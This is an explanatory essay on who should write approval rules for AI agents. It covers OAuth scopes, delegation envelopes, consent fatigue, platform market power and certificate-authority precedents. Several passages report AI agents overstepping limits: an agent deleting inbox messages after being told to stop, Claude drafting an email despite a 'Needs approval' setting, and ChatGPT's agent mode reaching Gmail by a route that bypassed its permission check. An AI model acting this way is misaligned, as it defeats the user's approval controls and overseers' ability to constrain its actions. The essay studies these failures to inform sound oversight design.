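# Who should set the approval rules for AI agents: standards bodies, platforms or regulators

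## What an approval layer does, and who could write its rules

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, websites or accounts on someone's behalf. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot can recommend a flight. Before an agent pays, deletes, sends or signs anything, the action normally has to pass through an approval layer, the rules and software that determine whether it goes ahead. This layer may be as small as a pop-up with two buttons or run through the systems of several companies that have never dealt with each other directly.

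Standards bodies, technology companies and governments are all writing rules for approval layers. Whoever writes the rules decides which agents may act, how often a person has to confirm an action, and what evidence exists when an agent makes an expensive mistake.

Suppose a traveller's meeting has moved, and she tells an agent to rebook her flight for up to $300. The agent searches the airline's fares and finds one seat that would get her there on time, but it costs $340.

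### From request to record

The airline's server has to establish who is calling. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, separates checking whether the agent software is the client it claims to be from checking whether a real user, the principal, has delegated authority to it. Many agents act under the user's own login, so the airline receives a request from the traveller's account and cannot tell that software sent it.

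OAuth is the usual tool for keeping user and software apart. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the version in wide use. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's open standards. Without OAuth, a traveller who wanted an outside application to manage her bookings would have to hand over her password, and with it access to her whole account. With OAuth, the application sends her to the airline's own login page. She signs in, the airline shows her what access the application is requesting, and if she agrees, the airline issues the application a token, a string of characters that gives access to part of the account. The application never receives her password, and the airline can cancel the token without affecting anything else.

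Each token has a scope, which states the limits of the delegation. The scope should include the $300 limit, but ordinary OAuth has trouble expressing it because a scope is typically a short label such as "change bookings". Labels are enough for reading a profile but not for authorizing a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant, so the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* adds structured fields that can specify such details. If the airline supports these fields, its server can read the limit and refuse a $340 sale. Otherwise, the token covers a booking change at any price, and the $300 limit appears only in the traveller's instruction to the model.

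Instructions are a weak way to limit an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The AI company Anthropic states in the documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces permission rules, while text in a prompt only shapes what the model tries to do.

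Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish between a grant and an approval. A grant passes part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The traveller granted her agent $300, and agreeing to $340 would be an approval. Zhou and Zhang add that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so permission to read her bookings does not allow the agent to charge her card.

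Most systems then choose one of three responses. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. The paper sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. The agent should be allowed to search fares, but not to send the traveller's passport scan to an unknown website. A person should decide whether it can buy a non-refundable ticket $40 over her limit.

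The order in which software checks these rules changes the result. Suppose the traveller has allowed every tool the airline offers and has also written a rule to ask her before any purchase. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so it would stop and prompt her. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for another company's agent software, gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so an agent with the same rules in its configuration file would buy the ticket without asking her. Neither rule syntax can express "more than $300", because both match patterns of text. A price limit needs separate checking code.

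### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a more exact account of what an agent may do without asking. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions a user or institution has authorised in advance. An action falls inside it if four conditions hold together: the agent has understood the task, its evidence is admissible, it has followed a permitted procedure, and it has the authority. Software can rarely be certain of all four, so they also define a probabilistic version:

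Pr(task ∧ evidence ∧ procedure ∧ authority) ≥ α(R)

Here R is the severity of the action and α is the confidence it requires, which never falls as severity rises.

As a first example, with invented numbers, suppose an agent is booking a $280 fare. The software estimates a 98% probability that it has the right trip, 97% that the price is current, 99% that it has the right procedure, and 100% that the fare is within the traveller's limit. If those estimates are independent, the probability that all four are right is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.94. If the threshold for acting without approval is 0.80 for a free hold that the airline will release, and 0.99 for a non-refundable purchase, the agent may hold the seat on its own but must ask before paying.

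At $340 the authority term drops to zero, and so does the product. But "up to $300" might have meant $300 on top of the old fare, and in Armesto and Kolb's own travel example the $200 cap does apply to the difference in fares. If the software assigns a 30% probability to that reading, the joint probability is about 0.28, which meets neither threshold, so the agent has to go back to her.

The framework is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb report no trial of it. Its hardest practical problem is estimating the probabilities, since a model that misreads a request may still assign its reading a high probability. They do anticipate that an agent could get around a $300 limit with separate purchases, such as a $290 fare and then a $50 seat reservation, so the envelope needs a further condition on the whole sequence of actions.

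### Prompts, gates and flags

When the answer is "ask", the prompt has to give the traveller enough information to judge the request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action cut that to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps cut it to 33%. When the same facts were combined into one statement of consequences, the rate was 24%, though this last improvement is uncertain because the interval around the difference includes zero. The gain from showing more of the facts is large. For the flight, "This fare is $340; you set a limit of $300" is a better prompt than "Allow booking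 tool?"

The traveller may also be asleep. South describes an existing protocol for this, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. A service sends the request to her phone, and the agent continues with other work until she answers.

Her answer matters only if something outside the model blocks the purchase until she gives it. An approval gate suspends execution until an identified person decides. Approvals in Microsoft's agent workflows pause the flow at each stage and wait for a designated approver. An approval step from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also halts the automation, and by default it times out after seven days. A notification is much weaker, since the purchase goes ahead whether or not the traveller reads it. A flag in the request that states whether approval is needed is weaker still if the calling software sets it.

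Michael and Roesner (2026) found such a flag when they examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They had set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking, and the logged request contained "approvalRequired: false". When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. An unsent draft does little harm, but an airline that relied on such a field would sell the $340 ticket.

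An approval check can also work correctly but cover only one of several routes to the same action. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, freely reached a Gmail account that ChatGPT needed permission to open by its ordinary route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to try other paths after a refusal. Security engineers therefore separate the component that decides on a request from the one that intercepts it, and they care a good deal about where the interception happens. Docker warns that it enforces its permissions on the user's side, and that nobody should rely on them as a security boundary against untrusted agents. In the flight example, the airline's server is the one place that every purchase attempt has to reach.

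An approval should also stop counting if the price changes, for example if the traveller approves a $340 fare and it is $365 at checkout. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details the person reviewed, and their system checks again if any of those details change.

If she then cancels the trip, the approval layer has to revoke the agent's authority so that later actions fail. The revocation has to reach every system that still holds a token or a queued job. Zhou and Zhang note that a delayed operation can outlive its approval, and that a second agent working for the first may continue after the plan has changed. Products handle this unevenly. Michael and Roesner found that old sessions in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept their access to folders. The only permanent ways they found to withdraw it were to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the application.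 Only six of the 21 research designs they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The last part is the log. South observes that services often record an agent's request as if the user had made it. A token can instead name both the user and the agent, and the log can keep both names. For the flight, a useful record would also include the $300 limit, the $340 fare, the text of the prompt, and the time of her answer. Without those details, anyone settling a dispute over the extra $40 would have only her account and the agent company's to go on.

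### Consent fatigue

All of this assumes that the person reads the prompt. When people see too many requests, they start approving them by reflex, which is called consent fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

The largest measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them for approval. The 97% figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic got stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who were each shown one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared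 early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual approval with that reviewer. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

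*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited. In its simulation, a guard that escalates 500 actions a day can produce worse outcomes than one that escalates five. Its human data concern a separate problem, which is that people labelling 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

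The usual remedy is to have people set rules in advance. Yan tested it on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action individually. Another group first wrote standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves, and they tended to approve the actions. When the agent tried to add $12 of unrequested travel insurance, 19 of the 31 rule-writers who saw the prompt approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that reviewed every action.

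Yan recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. The rules were also very broad. Given only "always spend", "never spend" or "ask", a person will sensibly pick "ask", as 31 of the 35 did. A limit such as "up to $300, on flights, this week" lets her approve some spending in advance without approving all of it. Yan did not test rules with amounts, but an airline's server could apply such rules without interrupting anyone.

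The other remedy is to let a model review the actions, as Anthropic now does by default. In Yan's study, a model screened the actions for a third group and escalated all seven cases of overreach, but the people who then reviewed those cases approved 46% of them.

### What companies have to share

If one company owned the agent, the airline account and the payment system, it could build all these parts to its own design. The traveller's ticket involves several companies, so they have to share some information.

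| Part | What companies need in common | What each can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A name for the agent and its user that the airline can verify | How the agent's maker screens its customers |
| Delegation and scope | Fields for amount, permitted actions and expiry | How software turns "up to $300" into those fields |
| Decision | An order of precedence, if users carry their rules between products | Risk scores, fraud models, thresholds |
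| Prompt | The facts it must contain, such as price and payee | Layout and wording |
| Enforcement | Proof that a person approved this exact purchase | Where the checks sit inside the company's systems |
| Revocation | A cancellation signal and a deadline for acting on it | The design of the cancel button |
| Log | Identifiers that let two companies match their records | Storage and internal detail |

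Platforms can mostly handle the items in the private column on their own. According to the Singapore Consensus, the major platforms have independently developed similar tiers of human approval. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for instance, can ask a person to confirm a request or hand back control so the person can edit it. Separate designs cause more trouble for the items in the shared column. South warns that if each vendor builds its own identity system for agents, developers will have to write a separate connection for each, and each system will have its own weaknesses.

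### Who could write the rules

An open standards body, such as the IETF, publishes specifications that more than one member maintains and anyone may implement. It cannot make an airline adopt a specification or stop a company from shipping something incompatible. The most it can do is refuse to certify a product, if it runs a certification scheme. Its influence can still be considerable when its specifications are convenient to use. The Model Context Protocol, the leading method of connecting AI models to outside tools, had no authentication in its first design. South reports that its developers later settled on OAuth after feedback from users.

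A platform is a company that runs a marketplace, operating system, browser or online service through which agents must act. In this example, the airline and the agent's maker are both platforms. A platform can impose rules on anyone who needs its service, either by contract or by refusing the connection, and it can act quickly. Anthropic announced on August 7, 2026 that automated review would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, starting on August 14. Users could choose a different setting, and business customers on its Enterprise plan got more time. Still, with a week's notice, one company changed who approves an agent's actions by default for a large number of people. But a platform's rules apply only to its own service. Anthropic cannot require the airline to accept an approval that Claude collected, and the airline can influence the wording of Claude's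 prompt only by threatening to refuse Claude access. If most of the market adopts one platform's format anyway, that format becomes a de facto standard.

A regulator can bind companies that never agreed to its rules and penalise those that break them. It can order a platform to admit agents it would rather exclude. It can also decide who bears the loss when an agent overspends, even between parties with no contract, which a standards body or platform cannot do. But its authority stops at its borders, and its rules still have to be turned into working software. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but leaves open what the token contains and what the prompt displays, so an organisation with engineers has to decide both. A law could require the airline to honour any approval that meets a published standard. Without such a law, the airline is generally free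 to turn the agent away, even after the traveller has approved the $340.

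## How control of an approval standard becomes market and political power

The most obvious power an approval layer gives is to exclude agents, which an airline uses when it turns away the traveller's agent. Whoever sets the layer's rules has several other powers, most of which affect agents the airline has already let in.

### The levers

The threat of refusal can stop a useful agent before anyone builds it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model a user, an agent company and a platform that each invest before they agree how to share the gains. For example, the agent company adapts its software to one airline's site, which is worth little elsewhere. The three then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which they could join.

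Suppose automated rebooking is worth $100 if the user, the agent company and the airline all take part. If the airline can refuse the agent, no smaller group produces anything, and each party gets $33.33. An agent company that first has to spend $40 on integration won't build it, even though the project would have earned $60 more than it cost. Economists call this problem hold-up. Now suppose the law protects the user's right to send an agent, and the user and the agent company could produce $60 without the airline's cooperation. Their shares rise to $43.33 each and the airline's falls to $13.33, so the agent company can recover its $40 integration cost.

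Zhang and Xu would protect agents that meet a certified standard and let platforms refuse the rest. They do not favour an unlimited right to send agents, because an agent company bears only part of the harm when its software overloads a site or leaks other people's data. In their simulations, which they present as illustrations, the certification rule loses less value than leaving the choice wholly to either side. It also lets whoever writes the certification test decide which agents platforms cannot refuse.

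*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that secretly block or degrade agents, so the user may not know about the interference and sees only an agent that works badly. Platforms can also use their terms of service as a legal threat. *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) says Salesforce did this to keep companies like Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using data in Slack, which Salesforce owns. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds agent tools, and so has a stake in open access.

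A platform that admits a rival's agent can still design its approval prompts to discourage people from using that agent. Prompt design strongly affected what volunteers approved in a study by Hossain and colleagues. An airline could show "Pay $280?" when its own assistant makes a purchase and "Outside software wants to charge your card" when a rival's does. Both prompts are accurate. It may also matter whether the warning appears before the customer has seen the fare.

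Whoever sets the defaults decides for people who never open the settings. Anthropic changed who reviews actions in many Claude Code sessions by changing a default. A platform can also preselect its own assistant. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that recommendation algorithms let platforms control what people see, and that agents could let them control what people do. The preselected agent may serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers alongside its user's. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call these parties "shadow principals".

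A fee falls unevenly when the company that collects it also sells a competing agent. If an airline charges $6 for each purchase by an agent, the fee its own assistant pays stays within the company, while a rival that earns $8 on the sale keeps only $2. Charges may also come through licences. Suarez and Berger warn in *Agentic AI* that standards for connecting agents could carry patent or software licensing obligations. Some charges do cover real costs, since platforms told Pattison and colleagues that agents answering a single query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user.

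The operator of an approval service also sees every request that passes through it, including the ones people turn down. If the operator runs a marketplace, it can learn what its rivals' customers want and what prices they refuse. An organisation that only publishes a specification, as the IETF does with OAuth, does not see these requests.

Users have more to lose when an agent's approval is revoked than when it is refused at the start, because they already have standing permissions, saved preferences and perhaps a half-finished booking. A platform can threaten users as well as the agent's maker. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a person's own logged-in browser.

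Liability depends on what the rules count as a valid approval. Suppose the traveller says she never agreed to $340. If the specification treats any live token as proof of consent, the loss falls on her or her agent's maker. If it requires a signed record of the exact price, an airline that failed to collect one has a weak case. A court can override the specification, but few people will sue over $40. *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* (Donahoe and Komaitis, 2026) makes the general point that AI standards determine who bears risk and who can intervene when a system fails.

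Whoever writes a specification also knows about each change before anyone else, and can have a compatible product ready on the day it takes effect. Rivals may spend the following weeks repairing their software. Pattison and colleagues compare such incompatible redesigns with the case of C.R. Bard, which altered its biopsy gun so that other makers' needles no longer worked in it.

### The cost of extra prompts

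The number of prompts is the easiest of these levers to calculate with. Suppose 10% of users give up at each extra prompt. An agent that needs one prompt completes 90% of its purchases. A rival that needs three completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which is 19% fewer, though no rule excludes it. The gap depends heavily on the abandonment rate:

| Users lost at each prompt | Completed with one prompt | Completed with three | Rival's shortfall |
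|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94.1% | 4% |
| 5% | 95% | 85.7% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 72.9% | 19% |
| 20% | 80% | 51.2% | 36% |
| 30% | 70% | 34.3% | 51% |

Figures from a real installation process fall towards the upper rows of the table. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, runs an app store that competes with Apple's on iPhones in the EU. In 2025, under pressure from the EU's Digital Markets Act, Apple cut the steps for installing it from 15 to six. Epic said the share of users who gave up fell from 65% to 25% (MacRumors, 2025). If every step lost the same share of the remaining users, the loss per step was about 7% before the change and 5% after it.

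Fewer steps would not explain the whole improvement, because at the old rate of loss per step, a six-step process would still have lost about 34% of users. Epic Games says in *Apple’s Improved 6-Step Install Flow Proves That Scare Screens and Deceptive Design* that Apple also removed a warning screen and a dead end in the settings, which may account for the rest. Epic has an obvious interest in these numbers, and installing an app store is a bigger decision than buying a plane ticket.

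The rate of loss also probably falls with each prompt rather than staying constant, because people who have passed two prompts are likely to be more determined than those who quit at the first. If 10% of buyers quit at the first prompt, 5% of the rest at the second and 2.5% of those remaining at the third, the rival would complete 83.4% of purchases, only 7% fewer than the agent with one prompt.

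Some abandoned purchases benefit the user, such as the $12 of unrequested insurance in Yan's experiment. A low completion rate therefore does not prove that a platform is self-preferencing, meaning that it treats its own product better than rivals that depend on it. Stronger evidence would be that the platform's own agent faces fewer prompts than rival agents for the same action at the same risk.

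### Why one standard tends to win

An approval standard becomes more useful as more companies accept it. Agent makers build for the standard that most shops use, and shops adopt the one that most agents can meet. This network effect favours whichever standard gets ahead early.

Supporting several approval standards also costs money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a shop sells $1 million a year through agents at a 10% profit margin. Agents that use a minor standard account for 3% of those sales, or $3,000 in profit. If supporting that standard costs $5,000 a year, the shop will drop it. A retailer 100 times larger would earn $300,000 from the same 3% and keep supporting the standard. But each small shop that drops it gives users another reason to leave the agents that depend on it, which makes the standard less attractive to the remaining shops.

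Users also have reasons not to switch agents. A traveller who changes agents has to reconnect her accounts and set her limits again, and she may lose the old agent's activity log. A better standard also faces a coordination problem. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, point out that a challenger to an established network has to persuade many parties to move together. Their examples of hubs that became hard to avoid include Visa and Mastercard.

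The company that gains this position may be the agent's maker. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, expect agents with many users to bargain for better prices, which would then attract more users. Such an agent could represent a modest share of buyers in each of several markets. In their example, it represents 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, so a retailer that sells all three cannot easily ignore it. The agent's maker could then tell shops which approval format to accept.

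### When adapters and multi-homing help

Concentration weakens if users can use several services in parallel (multi-homing). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents make this easier, since a personal agent can draw on many sources and apply its user's own ranking to them.

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, expect agents to make closed platforms largely ineffective. An agent can read two companies' documentation and write an adapter, code that translates between their formats. Where a company offers no interface for software, the agent can operate the web page as a person would. They report that agents' scores on WebArena, a test of such web tasks, rose from under 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, against 78% for humans.

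Approvals are harder to transfer between systems than most data because they depend on trust as well as format. An adapter can convert a $300 limit from one format to another, but it cannot make the airline trust the company that signed the approval. Adapters help most when the specification is public, services accept signatures from several issuers, and no contract forbids the connection. Otherwise, the agent can use the airline's web page instead, though the airline can try to block the agent there or sue its maker.

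Translation errors also matter more for approvals. Marro and Torr acknowledge that models sometimes omit critical fields when they map one format to another. If the missing field is the price limit, permission to spend up to $300 becomes permission to spend any amount. Marro and Torr concede that lock-in may move from the platform to the agent company, which is the outcome Agranat and Gal fear.

### From market power to political power

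Governments often lack the staff to write detailed technical rules, so a law may instead require companies to follow an existing standard, a practice called incorporation by reference. If the law refers to the latest version of the standard, the committee that maintains it can change companies' legal duties without a vote in any parliament. If the law names a specific edition, companies may have to follow one that engineers no longer use.

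In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli describe how widespread this deference is. Governments have written a preference for private international standards into the World Trade Organization treaty and many national laws. Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews to find out who gets their way in private standards bodies. In their account, influence depends on whether a country's companies learn of proposals early and take a common position, not on the country's economic power. American interests tended to prevail in financial reporting and European interests in product standards, because each side's domestic institutions suited the international body in that field.

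AI companies have a similar early start with agents. Marro and Torr note that two prominent protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, each began at a single company. Donahoe and Komaitis advise governments to coordinate their ministries' work in standards bodies and form blocs with like-minded countries, which fits Büthe and Mattli's findings. They also advise governments to require open interfaces when buying AI systems.

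Farrell and Newman distinguish two powers that a state can draw from a network. The panopticon effect is the power to obtain information that passes through a central hub, and the chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the hub. To use either, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The US and its allies together had both for SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange transfers, so they could monitor it and exclude others from it. With the internet, the US could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

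A specification that anyone can implement independently gives a government little leverage. A registry of accepted agents or a central approval server gives it much more, because a court or ministry could order the operator to release its logs or delist agents from a hostile country. Boulos gives two precedents from other industries. US law enforcement avoided the need for a warrant by buying passengers' flight data from airlines, until public scrutiny ended the programme. The Justice Department can also ask Apple to remove apps from its store.

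In *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, Pyzyk (2026) considers agent interoperability the leading candidate for a chokepoint in AI and wants the US to lead in setting the standards. But Pyzyk's own precedent shows that using such a position can backfire. The US government oversaw the internet's master list of domain names for decades, and in the early 2000s the Bush administration blocked the creation of .xxx addresses for pornography. According to Pyzyk, this did lasting damage to trust in the independence of internet governance and helped Russia and China argue against American influence. Other states can also copy this method. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell describes a period in which the US faces such pressure itself.

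An approval standard also governs its users directly, without state backing. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* calls code a regulator because software and hardware set the terms on which people live online. A traveller can break a law and contest it afterwards, but she has no such option when a server rejects her token. The code also limits what she can ask for. An ordinary OAuth scope, for example, leaves out her $300 spending limit, though probably nobody intended that as a policy on household spending.

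Lessig thought that markets and social norms might restrain the power of code. Applying this argument to AI agents, Boulos replies that markets have amplified that power and that only law remains to restrain it.

### Exit, forks and antitrust law

In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) has more confidence in markets. Yoo argues that because adoption is voluntary, the companies and people who use standards decide which one prevails, and that standards are easier to change than statutes. Yoo admits that an industry can capture a standards process and that standards can get caught up in trade wars, but says the same objections apply to government rules.

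Whoever controls agents' access has less power over people who can go elsewhere. An airline that treats agents badly may lose bookings to a competitor, and an agent maker with a quarter of the customers can threaten to send them to one. A small agent company can't make that threat, and neither can a traveller who needs the only flight that arrives on time.

Dissatisfied users of an open standard can also fork it, which means copying the specification and developing their own version. Services that accept the original will not automatically accept the fork. An airline's server, for example, will reject approvals in the new format until the airline decides to support them. A threat to fork is most credible when several large companies back it, and the original's author then has a reason to compromise before they leave.

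Specialists disagree about how well antitrust law can deal with this power. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that competition law works slowly but adapts to new markets, while rules written specifically for large platforms soon become outdated. Pattison and colleagues expect little from ordinary US antitrust doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to aid competitors, and a platform that refuses outside agents will rely on that decision. Large agent companies may also escape antitrust action. Agranat and Gal note that an agent with 25% of a retailer's buyers falls well below the usual threshold for monopoly cases, even if the retailer cannot afford to lose those buyers.

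US consumer law may cover some conduct that antitrust law misses. Pattison and colleagues argue that a platform that advertises full access but secretly degrades its customers' agents could be deceiving those customers under the Federal Trade Commission Act. A platform that openly refuses access is harder to challenge on that ground.

Pattison and colleagues see more promise in cases about redesigns, including those over Bard's biopsy gun and Microsoft's treatment of rival browsers. One test in such cases is whether the change would make economic sense for the company if it did not exclude competitors. A gate that rejected every outside agent and did nothing for users would fail that test. Requiring two additional prompts for a rival's agent would be much harder to condemn, because the platform can usually point to some fraud they might prevent.

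## Two earlier approval layers: website certificates and Apple's tracking prompt

Companies were setting approval rules for other companies before AI agents. Browser makers choose which companies may vouch for websites, and since 2021 Apple has set the rules for how iPhone apps ask permission to track people. Regulators have challenged both arrangements, with different results.

### How a browser decides to trust a site

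When the traveller opens her airline's site, the server sends her browser a certificate, a file that ties the airline's domain name to a cryptographic key. An issuer, also called a certificate authority, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser traces the signature back to a root certificate and looks for that root in its root store, a list that the maker of the browser or operating system maintains. It also checks that the domain name matches and that the certificate hasn't expired. If a check fails, she sees a warning page instead of the airline's site.

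Any issuer on the list can sign a certificate for any website, including one that already has a certificate from another issuer. One careless issuer puts every site at risk, so browser makers have good reason to be strict about which issuers they include.

### Who decides which issuers count

The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and companies whose software checks certificates, mostly browser makers. Its *Bylaws* require a proposal to win two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and 50% plus one of those cast by the software companies. Outsiders can join discussions as "interested parties" but cannot vote, and neither can the website owners who have to install the certificates.

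The bylaws also state that the Forum has no regulatory powers. Its rules matter because browser makers require every issuer in their root stores to follow them. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) describes the rules as consensus-driven and states that no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to them. Google still makes decisions about protecting Chrome's connections at its "sole discretion", and it can add its own rules. From September 2027, for example, it will generally accept only two root certificates per issuer.

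Some of these additions affect people who aren't using a browser. Businesses have long used public certificates to let one company's server recognise another's software. Google is ending support for certificates that do this as well as identify websites. According to DigiCert (2025), one of the largest issuers, all public issuers have announced that they will stop selling these certificates for the web, because they need Chrome to keep accepting the certificates they issue.

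Google has removed issuers that fell short. In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla mailing list pointed out questionable certificates from Symantec, whose brands included VeriSign and GeoTrust. Investigators found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about security problems at those organisations for some time. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a two-stage removal during 2018, to give sites time to replace their certificates. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of building new infrastructure.

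In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates Entrust issued after 11 November, while older ones would keep working until they expired. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome team cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew trust, according to Nelson's *Bringing Stability to an Uncertain World* (2025), a DigiCert post aimed at winning Entrust's customers. Seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust (2025) said it had sold its public certificate business to another rival, Sectigo. A second Google post titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* covers the removal of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in 2025.

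A shop needs a certificate that works for every visitor, so a certificate that one popular browser rejects is nearly worthless. An issuer that loses Chrome's trust therefore can't make up for it by selling to people who prefer Firefox. Google is in a similar position on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using its own root store. Companies can, however, override Chrome's decision on their internal networks by installing a root on their own machines.

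### The fight over expiry dates

Browser makers have spent years trying to make certificates expire sooner. A shorter life limits the damage when a domain changes hands or an issuer makes a mistake, but it also means more frequent replacements for website owners. The Forum's votes, without abstentions, show how the issuers' position changed:

| Vote on shorter lifetimes | Issuers, yes–no | Browser side, yes–no | Result |
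|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1–24 | 2–2 | Failed |
| 2019 | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| 2025 | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

Browser makers split over the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), with Google and Mozilla in favour and Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 against. Two years later they all supported the forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), which would have cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 825 days to about a year. It failed because only 11 of the 31 certificate issuers that voted yes or no supported it, and it needed 21.

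The issuers had reasons beyond their own convenience. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained Entrust's vote and complained that the proposal came with no comprehensive security analysis. In a DigiCert poll that Bailey cited, 81% of the customers who responded opposed the change, and 70% used no automation to replace certificates. Those customers would have had to do twice as much manual work, and the issuers were the only voters with a commercial reason to speak for them.

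Apple then imposed the limit without the Forum. In February 2020 it told a Forum meeting that its systems would reject certificates issued on or after 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days. Coclin (2020), in the DigiCert post *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, calls the decision unilateral. In May, three and a half months before the deadline, Santoni (2020), of the Italian company Aruba, asked Apple for clarification in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, a message to the Forum's mailing list. Santoni understood that Apple would treat a longer certificate as a violation of its root policy, but the published notice didn't mention this.

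Google announced the same limit for Chrome in *Certificate Lifetimes*. Soroko and Callan (2025) recall in *Root Causes 486*, an episode of Sectigo's podcast, that Mozilla followed and that the Forum then adopted the limit by ballot. Issuers already had to obey the limit by the time of the vote.

Apple pursued the next cut through the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the maximum certificate life to 47 days by March 2029. According to Hicks, the limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027. The ballot also requires issuers to recheck who controls a domain after 10 days, instead of 398.

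No issuer voted against it. Six that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now voted yes, and three others, including Entrust, abstained. Automation had become more common, so some issuers may have changed their minds. They had also learned in 2020 that a no vote wouldn't stop Apple. The 25–0 vote fits both explanations, so it doesn't prove that the issuers were free to refuse.

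### The EU's attempt to overrule the browsers

European governments supervise "qualified" issuers, which can sell qualified website authentication certificates, or QWACs. A QWAC names the person or company behind a site as well as its domain. Browsers could ignore these certificates until the EU revised its electronic identity law, eIDAS.

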